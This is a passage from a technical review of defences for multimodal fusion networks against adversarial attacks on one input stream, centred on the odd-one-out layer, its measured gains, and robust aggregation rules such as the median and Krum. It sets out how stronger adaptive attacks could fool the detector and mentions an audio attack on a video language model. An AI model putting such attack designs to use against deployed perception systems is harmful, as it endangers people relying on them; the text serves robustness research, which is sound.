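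9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 for each of the other streams.
10. Add the two totals, and use the gradient of the sum to update the odd-one-out network, the experts and the final layers.

Step 5 matters most for robustness because the attacker's gradient passes through both the experts and the odd-one-out network. An attack can therefore succeed by corrupting the experts that read the attacked stream, by making that stream look consistent with the others, or by doing some of both. Each update changes which attacks work, so the network trains on attacks that work against its latest version. If the attacks targeted the original undefended network instead, the odd-one-out network could learn to recognise that one type of attack, and an attacker who knew about the defence would produce a different type.

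Both loss totals affect the odd-one-out network, since the task loss also depends on the weights the network assigns. Training can therefore shift weight towards an expert simply because its predictions are better, so the network's outputs are not pure estimates of which stream is under attack.

The network trains on $k$ attacked examples for every clean one. With three streams, attacks make up three quarters of the training inputs, far more than a car should encounter on the road, so the network tends to overestimate the probability of an attack. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to "the camera is the odd one" and 0.5 to "all clean". These two cases are equally common in training, so if camera attacks actually affected one input in a thousand, the same evidence would justify a probability of only about 0.001 that the camera is the odd one. This bias does little harm when the streams are redundant,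 because leaving out a clean camera then loses almost no information, but it does more harm when the camera carries information that the other streams lack.

Yang and colleagues freeze the encoders for two reasons. Encoders trained on attacked data usually become less accurate on clean data, and training them takes a lot of computation. The saving in trained parameters depends on the task:

| Task | Frozen encoders | Trained fusion part | Share trained |
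|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes (KITTI) | 201.1 million | 6.8 million | 3% |
| Film reviews (CMU-MOSI) | 253.4 million | 12.3 million | 5% |
| Kitchen videos (EPIC-Kitchens) | 30.8 million | 57.9 million | 65% |

Generating the attacks still takes computation when the encoders are frozen, because the attacker's gradient has to pass through the encoder of the attacked stream. With three streams and ten-step attacks, like those used in testing, each update needs 30 gradient computations before the training step. The frozen encoders also remain as vulnerable as before, so an attack can still shift $z_i^*$ a long way, and the defence depends entirely on how the network processes the embedding afterwards.

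### Features spread over space or time

So far, each embedding has been a single list of numbers. In a detector, an embedding is usually a grid with one list for each region of the scene, and in a video it may be a series with one list for each moment. If the grids of all the streams line up, the odd-one-out network and the experts can be convolutional networks with $1 \times 1$ filters, which apply the same small calculation to the features at each position separately. Yang and colleagues use this version for the car detector.

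The layer then outputs a map of probabilities rather than a single set. It can exclude the camera in one corner of the scene and use it everywhere else, which should help against an attack confined to a small patch. This depends on good alignment, because a calibration fault that shifts the lidar grid by one cell makes the layer compare two different parts of the road at each position. The training attacks also alter the whole image, so the label "camera attacked" presumably applies at every position, including those where the features have hardly changed.

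In tests where the odd-one-out network compared predictions instead of raw embeddings, Yang and colleagues gave each stream its own complete model. For kitchen videos and film reviews, they used the differences between the models' logits, which are the scores for each possible answer before they are converted into probabilities. For driving scenes, they used the differences between box coordinates and between the confidence scores for each object. These differences are easy to interpret. If the camera model places a car two metres to the left of where the lidar model does, the difference in coordinates shows the conflict directly, and the odd-one-out network doesn't have to learn how the streams correspond.

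The final answers were nevertheless generally more accurate with raw embeddings, as was the identification of the odd one out. On the kitchen videos, an odd-one-out network that answered at random provided no protection, so the experts are of little use there unless the network chooses well among them.

### How much leaks through

The odd-one-out network can identify the attacked stream correctly but with less than full confidence. For example, when stream 2 of a three-stream detector is under attack, the network outputs 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. The expert that omits stream 2, $e_2$, gets a weight of 0.85. The other three experts, which all read stream 2, share the remaining 0.15.

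Suppose, as in the earlier averaging example, that a clean stream scores 1 for "car" and the attack has pushed stream 2 to −8. For simplicity, let each expert average the scores it reads. Then $e_2 = 1$, $e_1 = e_3 = (-8+1)/2 = -3.5$ and $e_4 = (-8+1+1)/3 = -2$. The output is

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-3.5 - 3.5 - 2) = 0.40.$$

It is still positive, so the network detects the car, whereas plain averaging gave −2. But the attack has lowered the score from 1 to 0.40. If the attacker pushes stream 2 to a general score $s$ and the weights stay the same, the output is

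$$0.933 + \frac{s}{15}.$$

The output moves by a fifteenth of any change in $s$, compared with a third under plain averaging, so the layer weakens the attack by a factor of five. The car is no longer detected once $s$ falls below −14, and at $s = -100$ the output is −5.7. The attack's effect has no fixed bound, because for any positive weight on the experts that read stream 2, an $s$ of large enough magnitude outweighs the clean streams.

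Real experts are shallow networks that may learn to limit the damage, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will. Clipping each expert's score to between −5 and 5 would enforce a limit. With these weights, the three contaminated experts could then subtract at most $0.15 \times 5 = 0.75$, so the output could not fall below 0.10.

However, the weights depend on the attacked embedding, which can help the defence. A stream with a score of −100 should look much stranger than one with −8. If the odd-one-out network assigned a 99.9% probability to the attacked stream being the odd one out, the output at $s = -100$ would be about 0.96. An attacker may then do better with a moderate change that damages the contaminated experts without raising that probability so high.

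The attacker can also manipulate the weights directly. With $s = -8$, the three contaminated experts average −3. If $p$ is the weight on $e_2$ and the others share the rest equally, the output is $4p - 3$. Lowering $p$ from 0.85 to just under 0.75 makes the output negative, so the car is no longer detected, even though the odd-one-out network still identifies the right stream with high confidence.

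Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, derived a general bound that separates these two routes. For a mixture $f(x) = \sum_i p_i(x) f_i(x)$ whose weights come from a softmax over linear scores $\langle s_i, x\rangle$, the sensitivity to small input changes satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \sum_i p_i(x) L_i + \Big\|\sum_i p_i(x) f_i(x)\,(s_i - \bar s(x))\Big\|,$$

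where $L_i$ is the largest sensitivity of expert $i$ and $\bar s$ is the weighted average of the $s_i$. The first term comes from changes in the experts' outputs and the second from changes in the weights. With two experts at equal weight, the second term becomes $\tfrac14 \|(f_1 - f_2)(s_1 - s_2)\|$, so it is large when the experts disagree at a point where the choice between them is open.

In experiments on ordinary image classification, Puigcerver and colleagues found that attacks often changed which experts the network used, yet the mixtures were still more robust than standard networks of the same computational cost. They explain this by redundancy, since many experts gave similar answers. That reassurance does not extend to the odd-one-out layer. Its experts give similar answers on clean data, but under attack one expert is clean and the others are contaminated, so they disagree exactly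 when the choice matters. (The bound itself does not apply directly either, because the odd-one-out network is not a linear function followed by a softmax.)

### Choosing one expert instead

A hard choice uses only the expert with the highest probability. In the example, it would output exactly 1 however far the attacker pushed stream 2, as long as $e_2$ still had the highest probability. The table compares the two rules for $s = -8$, with the other three experts sharing the remaining probability equally.

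| Probability that stream 2 is the odd one | Weighted sum | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.50 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | −2.2 | −3.5 or −2 |

The hard choice can work under much more uncertainty, since the correct answer only has to rank first, but when it fails, it fails completely. A tiny change in the input can move the output from 1 to −3.5 if it makes another expert rank first. Shazeer and colleagues warned of "theoretically scary discontinuities" in layers that keep only the top few experts, though they had not seen them cause trouble in practice. However, they did not test against an attacker, who would search for such jumps. On clean data, if the layer wrongly suspects the camera, a hard choice also discards all the information that only the camera carries, while a weighted sum keeps part of it.

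Training becomes harder too. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the selected expert the same, so the gradient of the task loss with respect to the odd-one-out network is zero almost everywhere. Xue and Marculescu deal with this by replacing the hard choice during training with a soft approximation called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log G_i + b_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log G_j + b_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

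$G_i$ is the gate's output for expert $i$, $b_i$ is random noise, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a choice of one expert. Training either lowers $\tau$ gradually or uses the hard choice to compute the output and the soft version only for the gradient. An attacker can also use the soft version for the gradient. PGD may fail against a hard choice only because it finds no useful gradient, and a test that doesn't allow for this would overstate the robustness.

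Selecting only one expert can also leave the others undertrained, because an expert that the gate rarely picks learns little, performs badly, and then gets picked even less. Xue and Marculescu therefore train every expert fully before the gate starts to choose. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues is partly protected from this problem because every update contains one clean input and one attack on each stream, so each expert is the right choice once.

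In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a camera-lidar detector with three experts, one for lidar, one for the camera and one for both. They first train the experts on clean data and freeze them. They then switch off the camera in a third of cases and the lidar in another third, and train a router to pick the right expert. As in the odd-one-out network, the router learns from labels with a cross-entropy loss, so it can make a hard choice without a gradient from the detection task. It chooses separately for each candidate object, using the features around that object's position, so it can handle a sensor that has failed in only part of the scene.

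Park and colleagues' method works with only two streams because a switched-off sensor can be recognised without comparing it to another. Their training does not include a sensor that appears to work normally but gives false readings, which is what an attacker would try to produce.

One compromise between the weighted sum and the single choice is to use the two highest-ranked experts, which helps in some networks. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added mixture-of-experts layers to image classifiers and trained them on attacked images. The classifiers consistently withstood attacks better with two active experts than with one. But all of those experts read the same image. In the odd-one-out layer with three streams, every expert except the correct one reads the attacked stream, so using a second expert would let that stream's features back into the output.

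Lowering the temperature of the odd-one-out network's softmax looks more promising. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises 0.85 to 0.99 and cuts the contaminated experts' share from 15% to 1%. In the example, the output rises from 0.40 to 0.96, and the gradient does not vanish. But if the network gave 0.85 to the wrong stream, halving the temperature would also raise that weight to 0.99 and cut the weight of the expert that omits the attacked stream from 0.05 to about 0.003.

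## Measured gains against an attack on one stream

The main evidence for the odd-one-out layer comes from experiments that Yang and colleagues presented in 2021 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They tested the layer on the three tasks already described, each with three streams. The kitchen videos (EPIC-Kitchens) have 126 possible verbs and 331 possible nouns. The driving scenes (KITTI) contain pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. The network also rates the film reviews (CMU-MOSI) on a seven-point scale.

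The main attack is the adaptive ten-step PGD attack described earlier, with a limit of 8/256 instead of 16/256 for the pictures in the kitchen videos and film reviews. PGD doesn't work on text, so the attacker instead replaces one word per sentence, prioritizing the words that matter most to the prediction.

Yang and colleagues compared the layer with two other methods, the gate of Kim and colleagues and the latent ensemble layer of Kim and Ghosh. Both were originally trained on noise and missing data, but Yang and colleagues retrained them on single-source attacks, which makes the comparison fairer. The oracle is again a model that uses only the two clean streams.

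| Task | Condition | Gate | Odd-one-out layer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars (average precision) | No attack | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| | Attack on camera | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | Attack on lidar depth | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Attack on stereo depth | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, verbs (% correct) | No attack | 60.9 | 61.5 | – |
| | Attack on picture | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
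| | Attack on motion | 35.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| | Attack on sound | 21.3 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| CMU-MOSI, two classes (% correct) | No attack | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| | Attack on sound | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Attack on video | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Attack on text | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The layer beats the gate in every row, by 28 to 48 points on attacked cars, 13 to 25 on verbs and 4 to 7 on sentiment. The latent ensemble layer did worse than the gate on cars and verbs, scoring 4.0 to 9.4 on attacked cars and 20.4% to 25.4% on verbs. It also scored only 71.4 on clean cars, so its training probably went badly on that task, which makes it a weak baseline there.

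Results for pedestrians and cyclists follow the same pattern as for cars. With the camera under attack, the layer scores 73.9 on pedestrians and 82.3 on cyclists, compared with 54.2 and 56.0 for the gate. Kitchen nouns are harder. When the picture is attacked, the layer identifies 24.2% of nouns correctly and gets both the verb and noun right in only 16.8% of clips, down from 31.4% on clean data.

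When the picture is attacked, the correct verb is among the layer's top five guesses in 83.2% of clips and among the gate's in 77.9%. The gap shrinks from 22 points for first guesses, as shown in the table, to about 5, so the attack often pushes the gate's correct answer out of first place but leaves it in the top five.

Yang and colleagues also report how each stream does alone on clean data, which allows a harder comparison than the oracle. In eight of the nine attacked rows, the better of the two unattacked streams, used alone, would have beaten the layer. The camera alone scores 92.9 on cars, for example, while the layer scores 87.8 with the lidar under attack and 89.8 with the stereo depth under attack. The exception is the attack on motion in the kitchen videos, where sound alone gets 40.7% of verbs and the layer 48.5%. This doesn't make the layer useless, since nobody knows in advance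 which stream an attacker will choose, but the layer mostly prevents damage and rarely gets the extra accuracy that is the usual reason for combining streams.

The layer does little harm to performance on clean data. The ordinary concatenation network scores 93.5 on cars, 59.0% on verbs and 79.8% on sentiment, so the layer scores about 3 points lower on cars and about 2 points higher on each of the others. In a separate comparison on KITTI, with both models trained for the same number of epochs, the layer scored 91.3 ± 2.7 and the ordinary model 92.8 ± 1.3 (standard deviations over three splits of the validation data). The gain on verbs probably doesn't come from finding the odd one out, because the gate and the latent ensemble layer gained about as much. The scores under attack are reported without standard deviations.

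### Detection rates and false alarms

Yang and colleagues also measured the odd-one-out network's accuracy in choosing among its four options, where chance is 25%. They tested both the version that reads raw embeddings, which produced the results above, and the version that compares the predictions of separate single-stream models.

| Task | Raw embeddings, clean | Raw embeddings, attacked | Predictions, clean | Predictions, attacked |
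|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 96.2% | 93.5–98.2% | 91.9% | 86.8–94.4% |
| CMU-MOSI | 94.8% | 86.4–95.3% | 80.3% | 78.5–90.4% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8% | 73.4–88.6% | 55.9% | 41.3–54.7% |

The ranges cover the three streams. With raw embeddings, the network does best on KITTI, where any one stream is nearly enough on its own, and worst on the kitchen videos, where the streams overlap least. On those videos, attacks on the picture are the hardest to locate (73.4%). The picture carries much of the information about nouns, which can't be checked against motion and sound because they don't record it.

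The figure of 66.8% means that the network wrongly flags a stream in a third of clean kitchen clips. Removing one stream from the ordinary network lowers its verb accuracy from 59.0% to 53.2% on average. If every false alarm completely removed a random stream, verb accuracy would therefore fall by a third of that difference, or about 2 points, and noun accuracy would fall by about the same amount. The measured loss is smaller. The layer labels 61.5% of clean verbs correctly, slightly more than the two alternatives, and 42.5% of clean nouns, slightly less than their 43.0% and 43.1%. The weighted sum presumably helps, because a false alarm usually leaves some weight on the expert that uses all three streams.

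But an average can hide the worst cases, and false alarms are unlikely to be random. A clean stream looks inconsistent when it contains something the others lack, which is also when removing it does the most harm. If a pan is visible but silent and nearly still, the picture is both the odd one out and the only evidence for the noun. Accuracy on the clips with false alarms would show how much this matters, but Yang and colleagues don't report it separately.

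False alarms also limit the use of the odd-one-out network as a warning system. Suppose an attacker alters one input in a thousand. On KITTI, with 3.8% false alarms, only about one alarm in 40 would correctly identify an attacked stream. On the kitchen videos, it would be about one in 400. The fusion layer still works despite these false alarms because it only shifts weight between experts, but a car that pulled over at every alarm would stop too often to be usable.

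The layer can also get a verb right when it names the wrong stream. If it got verbs right only when it named the right stream, and then did as well as the oracle, it would get about 41% of verbs right under an attack on the picture (73.4% of 55.8%). It actually gets 48.0%, so the experts that read the attacked stream must also give some right answers.

### What produces the gain

To test how much the odd-one-out network contributed, Yang and colleagues replaced it with one that answered at random. Without a working network to choose between them, the experts gave almost no protection on the kitchen videos or KITTI. On the kitchen videos, clean verb accuracy stayed at 59.6%, but under attack verb and noun accuracy both fell to 0.0%, whichever stream was attacked. On KITTI, the random version scored 17.9 on cars with the camera under attack and below 2 with either depth map under attack.

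The film reviews gave a different result.

| CMU-MOSI, two classes | Ordinary network | Random odd-one-out network | Trained odd-one-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.8% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| Attack on sound | 56.9% | 74.5% | 73.2% |
| Attack on video | 51.2% | 61.7% | 69.9% |
| Attack on text | 39.5% | 63.0% | 66.1% |

With the sound under attack, the random version does slightly better than the trained one (74.48% against 73.18%). This difference is too small to mean much, since a test on 700 segments would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, but the trained network adds no visible benefit here. The random version achieves 88% of the trained version's improvement over the ordinary network under the attack on text, and 56% under the attack on video. Most of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from training the experts and the final layers on attacked data.

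A likely reason is that the network can do without the sound. A model with only video and text gets 78.6%, about one point less than with all three streams. Training on attacked sound can make the fusion layer ignore sound on every input, which leaves the odd-one-out network nothing to detect. This doesn't work for text, the most informative stream, or for the picture in the kitchen videos, because always ignoring either one would lower clean accuracy too much. The odd-one-out network is useful when a stream is too valuable to ignore and the other streams can still reveal that it was attacked.

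The comparison with the gate is harder to interpret because three things change at once. Unlike the gate, the odd-one-out network learns from labels that identify the attacked stream, has enough layers to compare streams, and chooses among experts that exclude a stream completely. Yang and colleagues did not test a gate trained with the labels, or the odd-one-out layer without its identification loss, so their results can't show which change matters most.

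On the kitchen videos, the version that compares predictions identifies the attacked stream in only 41.3% of cases when the attack is on motion, yet the layer still classifies 37.0% of verbs correctly, slightly more than the gate. When the attack is on the picture or the sound, the layer classifies 38.7% and 31.1% correctly, well above the gate's 26.0% and 21.3%. Even a mediocre odd-one-out network can therefore beat the gate, which suggests that the experts are an important part of the gain, provided the choice among them is better than random.

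Raw embeddings still give better results than predictions under every attack. On KITTI, switching to predictions lowers the car score under attack by 5 to 10 points, and the cyclist score with the stereo depth under attack falls from 84.7 to 44.9. One explanation is that raw embeddings contain traces of the attack that a network can recognise without comparing streams. There is some evidence that this is not the full explanation, since replacing a word leaves no pixel noise and the network still correctly picks out the text in 86.4% of cases. However, a sentence with a strange word may look odd by itself.

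Replacing the sound of a clean clip with clean sound from another clip could separate the two explanations. The streams would then conflict, but none would contain traces of an attack. The network should flag the sound if it compares streams, but not if it only detects such traces. Yang and colleagues report no such test.

### Other kinds of attack

Yang and colleagues repeated the kitchen experiment with three other attacks: the transfer and targeted attacks described earlier, and a feature-level attack, which skips the encoder and changes the embedding directly. The ranges again cover the three streams.

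| Attack (verbs correct) | Latent ensemble layer | Gate | Odd-one-out layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive attack | 20.4–25.4% | 21.3–35.9% | 46.5–48.5% |
| Transfer | 51.4–54.5% | 52.0–56.9% | 53.2–58.0% |
| Targeted | 31.5–38.5% | 35.7–45.9% | 45.1–56.6% |
| Feature-level | 6.2–11.3% | 16.3–32.3% | 48.7–53.6% |

Under the transfer attack, the three defences perform nearly equally, so this attack alone gives no reason to prefer the odd-one-out layer. The layer even beats the oracle, scoring 58.0% against 55.8% when the picture is attacked. Yang and colleagues call the oracle an upper bound, but it isn't a strict one, because it discards a stream that a weak attack may leave partly usable and it didn't have the layer's additional training.

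The feature-level attack changes the embeddings directly, so it tests the fusion layer separately from the weakness of the encoders. The layer does better under this attack than under the standard one, while the gate does worse. But the limit of 3 on the change to each embedding has no obvious equivalent in pixels, so the two rows don't show which attack is stronger in general.

The targeted results give weak evidence that the untargeted attack was not as strong as it could have been. A targeted attack should lower accuracy less, because forcing a particular wrong answer should be harder than forcing any wrong answer, and because the target labels come from a random clip and are sometimes correct. Yang and colleagues give the second reason as the main explanation for why ordinary networks get any verbs right under the targeted attack. Yet with the picture under attack, the odd-one-out layer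 gets 45.1% of verbs right against the targeted attack and 48.0% against the untargeted one. If both attacks faced the same network, the untargeted attack must have missed some damaging changes it could have made. However, nouns show the opposite order (32.1% targeted, 24.2% untargeted), and the networks were probably not the same. The layer's clean verb accuracy is 61.5% in the standard and transfer experiments, 60.8% in the targeted one and 60.2% in the feature-level one, which suggests that Yang and colleagues retrained it for the last two.

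### The comparison with adversarial training

The obvious alternative is end-to-end adversarial training, which also trains the encoders on attacked examples. Yang and colleagues avoid it because it lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs and takes more computation, but they tested it only on the film reviews.

| CMU-MOSI, two classes | End-to-end adversarial training | Odd-one-out layer |
|---|---|---|
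| No attack | 61.2% | 82.0% |
| Attack on sound | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Attack on video | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Attack on text | 69.9% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training is slightly better under every attack and 21 points worse on clean data. But the figures in the left column cannot all be measurements of one network under worst-case attacks. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, yet in that column it is 9 to 13 points higher. The results for sound and video on the seven-point scale have the same problem, with accuracy of 36.0% on clean data, 42.1% with the sound under attack and 39.3% with the video under attack.

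Several things could explain this. The training may have included few or no clean examples, making clean inputs unfamiliar to the network. The network may have learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, since the attacker uses that label to compute it. Or the clean figure may come from a different model or be an error. In any of these cases, the 21-point gap is weak evidence of how much well-executed adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy.

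Later work improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) tests a network that recognises events from picture and sound. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% and accuracy under a PGD attack on the sound from 11.0% to 36.9%. The paper's own method, combined with adversarial training, reached 76.2% on clean data and 46.4% under the same attack.

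Zhang and colleagues, in their work on vulnerability-aware training, tested four fast variants of adversarial training on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset similar to CMU-MOSI. The undefended model scored 77.9% on clean data, and the four trained models scored between 78.7% and 79.3%. Under a strong PGD attack on all streams, the undefended model fell to 0% and the trained models to between 55.8% and 63.8%. Both the attack and the training worked on features that encoders had already extracted, and the training attacks were far weaker than the test attacks, which may be why clean accuracy did not drop. Neither study proves that adversarial training preserves clean accuracy in general, but a 20-point loss is clearly not the rule.

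The argument about computation is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues illustrate the saving with KITTI, where only about 3% of the parameters are trained, rather than with the kitchen videos, where about 65% are. The number of trained parameters is also a poor measure of computation, because each update needs 30 gradient computations for the attacks, and these pass through the encoders even when the encoders are frozen. Training the encoders would add six backward passes, one for each of the three clean and three attacked encodings. By this rough count, freezing saves perhaps 10% to 15% of the computation spent in the encoders. It saves a larger share of memory and lets a designer keep encoders that already work. The fast variants that Zhang and colleagues used avoid most of the attack computation by replacing the many-step attack with a single step.

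### How hard the attack tried

Since PGD can miss the worst change, every score under attack is only an upper limit on the true worst-case score. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences it examined, even though most came with attacks meant to be adaptive. The method was to read each defence's paper and code, form a hypothesis about why the defence might fail, and design an attack around that hypothesis. *MMCert* (2024) says that strong adaptive attacks could break most defences without a proof of robustness, with adversarial training as an exception. The odd-one-out layer partly fits that exception, because it trains on attacks against itself but leaves its encoders unchanged.

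Ten steps is few for an attack on a network with a separate component for detecting attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, calls the number of steps especially important to report, and Yang and colleagues do report it. The guide also includes a checklist, which a revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) works through item by item. One item is evidence that the attack has converged, meaning that more steps would do no further damage. Yang and colleagues show no results for 50 or 100 steps, and they mention no repeated attempts from different starting points. They also report only one size limit per stream for each kind of attack.

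The attacker's objective may matter more than the number of steps. The standard attack maximises the task loss only. Its gradient does pass through the odd-one-out network, so it has some incentive to mislead that network, but only as far as the next small step makes the final answer worse. When the odd-one-out network is nearly certain that stream $i$ is the odd one, the experts that read stream $i$ have almost no weight, and changes to the stream barely affect the output. A more determined attacker could add a term for the choice itself:

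$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta,\,x_{-i}),\,y\big) + \lambda \log o(z_i^*,\, z_{-i})_j, \qquad j \neq i.$$

The second term rewards changes that make all the streams look clean when $j = k+1$, and changes that make a clean stream look attacked when $j$ is the index of that stream. The second case may be worse for the defender, because expert $e_j$ then uses one attacked stream and one clean stream instead of one attacked and two clean. The attacker can try every $j$ and several values of $\lambda$ and keep the most damaging result.

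*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on its objective. The paper attacked only the sound in VideoLLaMA2, a language model that answers questions about videos. An attack that directly lowered the probability of the correct answer overturned 10.3% of the answers that had been correct. One that pushed the sound encoder's output away from its clean value overturned 89.1%, and a combination of all the paper's objectives overturned 96.0%. Testing only the first attack would therefore have made the model seem fairly robust. Longer optimisation also helped the attack more than additional data did. These attacks used one perturbation for all inputs, and on a second set of questions every objective overturned only 8% to 14% of answers, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

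Another weakness is that the odd-one-out layer was trained and tested on the same type of attack. The transfer attack is the only one that was clearly absent from training, and it is weaker than the attack used in training. A network that has learned to recognise ten-step PGD might miss an attack that distributes its changes differently, such as one that concentrates them in a small patch. All the attacks were also digital, and Yang and colleagues name physically realisable attacks as future work.

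### Later comparisons

There appears to be no published independent replication of these figures, and no published attack designed specifically to break the layer. The closest to a replication is *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, which lists the layer among its baseline defences as "single-source defensive fusion". Its discussion of results covers other defences but gives no score for this one. Any score would also have come from a different test, with two streams and an attack on both.

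Two other recent studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and the other *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, include attacks on a single stream but leave the layer out of their comparisons. In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) address nearly the same problem as the layer by training a classifier against PGD attacks on one randomly chosen stream, but their review of earlier defences does not mention it. A reader in 2026 therefore cannot tell whether the layer would beat current adversarial training on the same data under the same attack.

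Yang and colleagues chose late fusion for the layer because their early-fusion models were much less robust. With the sound under attack, an early-fusion transformer got 15.9% of the film reviews right, compared with 56.9% for late fusion. However, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* reports that early fusion was more robust than late fusion in camera-lidar detectors without adversarial training, and that the two performed similarly with it. The advantage of late fusion thus seems to depend on the task and the network.

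The same study found that training against attacks on one sensor can make a detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes this as a basic constraint on training fusion models and proposes training against attacks on several channels. The odd-one-out layer already partly does this, since every update attacks each stream in turn, though never two at once.

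## Median, trimmed mean and geometric median of modality embeddings

The odd-one-out layer has to learn from attacked examples which stream to distrust, and there is no proven limit on how far an attacker can push its output. A fixed formula such as the median can provide a limit without training. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 0.9 in the lidar stream and 1.1 in the stereo stream, and an attacker drives it to 100 in the camera stream. The mean is 34, while the median, the middle value, is 1.1. If the attacker raises 100 to 1,000, the mean rises to 334 and the median stays at 1.1.

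Most of the theory behind such robust aggregation rules comes from distributed learning, where many computers, called workers, train one model together. Some of them, called Byzantine workers, may send false updates. The mathematics also applies to streams because it concerns only a set of vectors, some of which are bad, but the experiments are much less applicable.

### Four rules and their breakdown points

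Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the embeddings, and let $f$ be the number of bad ones that the designer wants to tolerate. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately in each coordinate $j$:

$$[\mathrm{CM}(z)]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([z_1]_j, \dots, [z_n]_j\big).$$

The trimmed mean sorts the values in each coordinate, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. If $[z_{(i)}]_j$ is the $i$-th smallest value in coordinate $j$, then

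$$[\mathrm{TM}(z)]_j = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} [z_{(i)}]_j.$$

With three streams and $f=1$, trimming one value at each end leaves only the middle one, so the trimmed mean is the median. With four streams, trimming leaves two values, and their average is the usual definition of the median of four numbers. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests both rules in this setting, with four participants. With this definition, the two rules differ only when there are five or more streams.

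The geometric median treats each embedding as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(z) = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - z_i\|.$$

For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In more dimensions it has no general closed formula, but a standard procedure starts from the mean and repeatedly averages the embeddings, weighting each by one over its distance from the current estimate, so that distant embeddings have less influence. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), an early application to distributed training, shows that an approximate solution is also robust.

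Krum outputs one of the embeddings unchanged, namely the one closest to its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(z) = z_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|z_i - z_j\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the nearest neighbours of $z_i$. The original rule uses $n-f-2$ neighbours. With three streams and $f=1$ that is zero neighbours, so all the scores are zero and the rule cannot choose. As Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out, Krum requires $n-2f>2$, which means at least five streams to tolerate one bad one. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a version that counts $n-f$ neighbours, including the embedding itself. With three streams, their version finds the closest pair and outputs either member, since both have the same score.

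The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push the output arbitrarily far. For the mean it is $1/n$, since one bad input is enough, though many papers give it as 0, the limit for large $n$. For the coordinate-wise median the limit is one half, and *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) gives the same figure for the geometric median. The trimmed mean breaks down once there are more than $f$ bad inputs. With three streams, one bad embedding therefore cannot break either median, or the trimmed mean with $f = 1$.

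The next table shows the rules at work on embeddings with two coordinates. The clean streams send (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Rule | Attacked stream sends (100, 100) | Attacked stream sends (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (33.7, 33.7) | (1, 0.33) |
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Geometric median | (0.79, 0.79) | (1, 0) |
| Krum, adapted version | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (2, 0) |

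The crude attack does not affect Krum's output. But (2, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than the clean embeddings are to each other, so Krum may output the attacked embedding.

### Embeddings need a shared space

The median, trimmed mean and geometric median all assume that each coordinate means the same thing in every stream. Most multimodal networks don't satisfy this. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar, 2026) uses sentiment data in which a clip has 768 numbers for text, 74 for sound and 35 for the face, so most text coordinates have no counterpart in the other streams. In the paper's second dataset, text and voice both have 768 numbers, but one set comes from a language model and the other from a speech model, so coordinate 17 of the first has nothing to do with coordinate 17 of the second.

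Training with concatenation does not align the coordinates of the different embeddings. The first layer after concatenation computes $W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + W_3 z_3$, with separate weights for each stream. If we shuffle the coordinates of $z_1$ and the columns of $W_1$ in the same way, the output does not change, so the training loss does not favor one order over another. A designer therefore cannot simply replace the fusion layer of an ordinary fusion network with a median.

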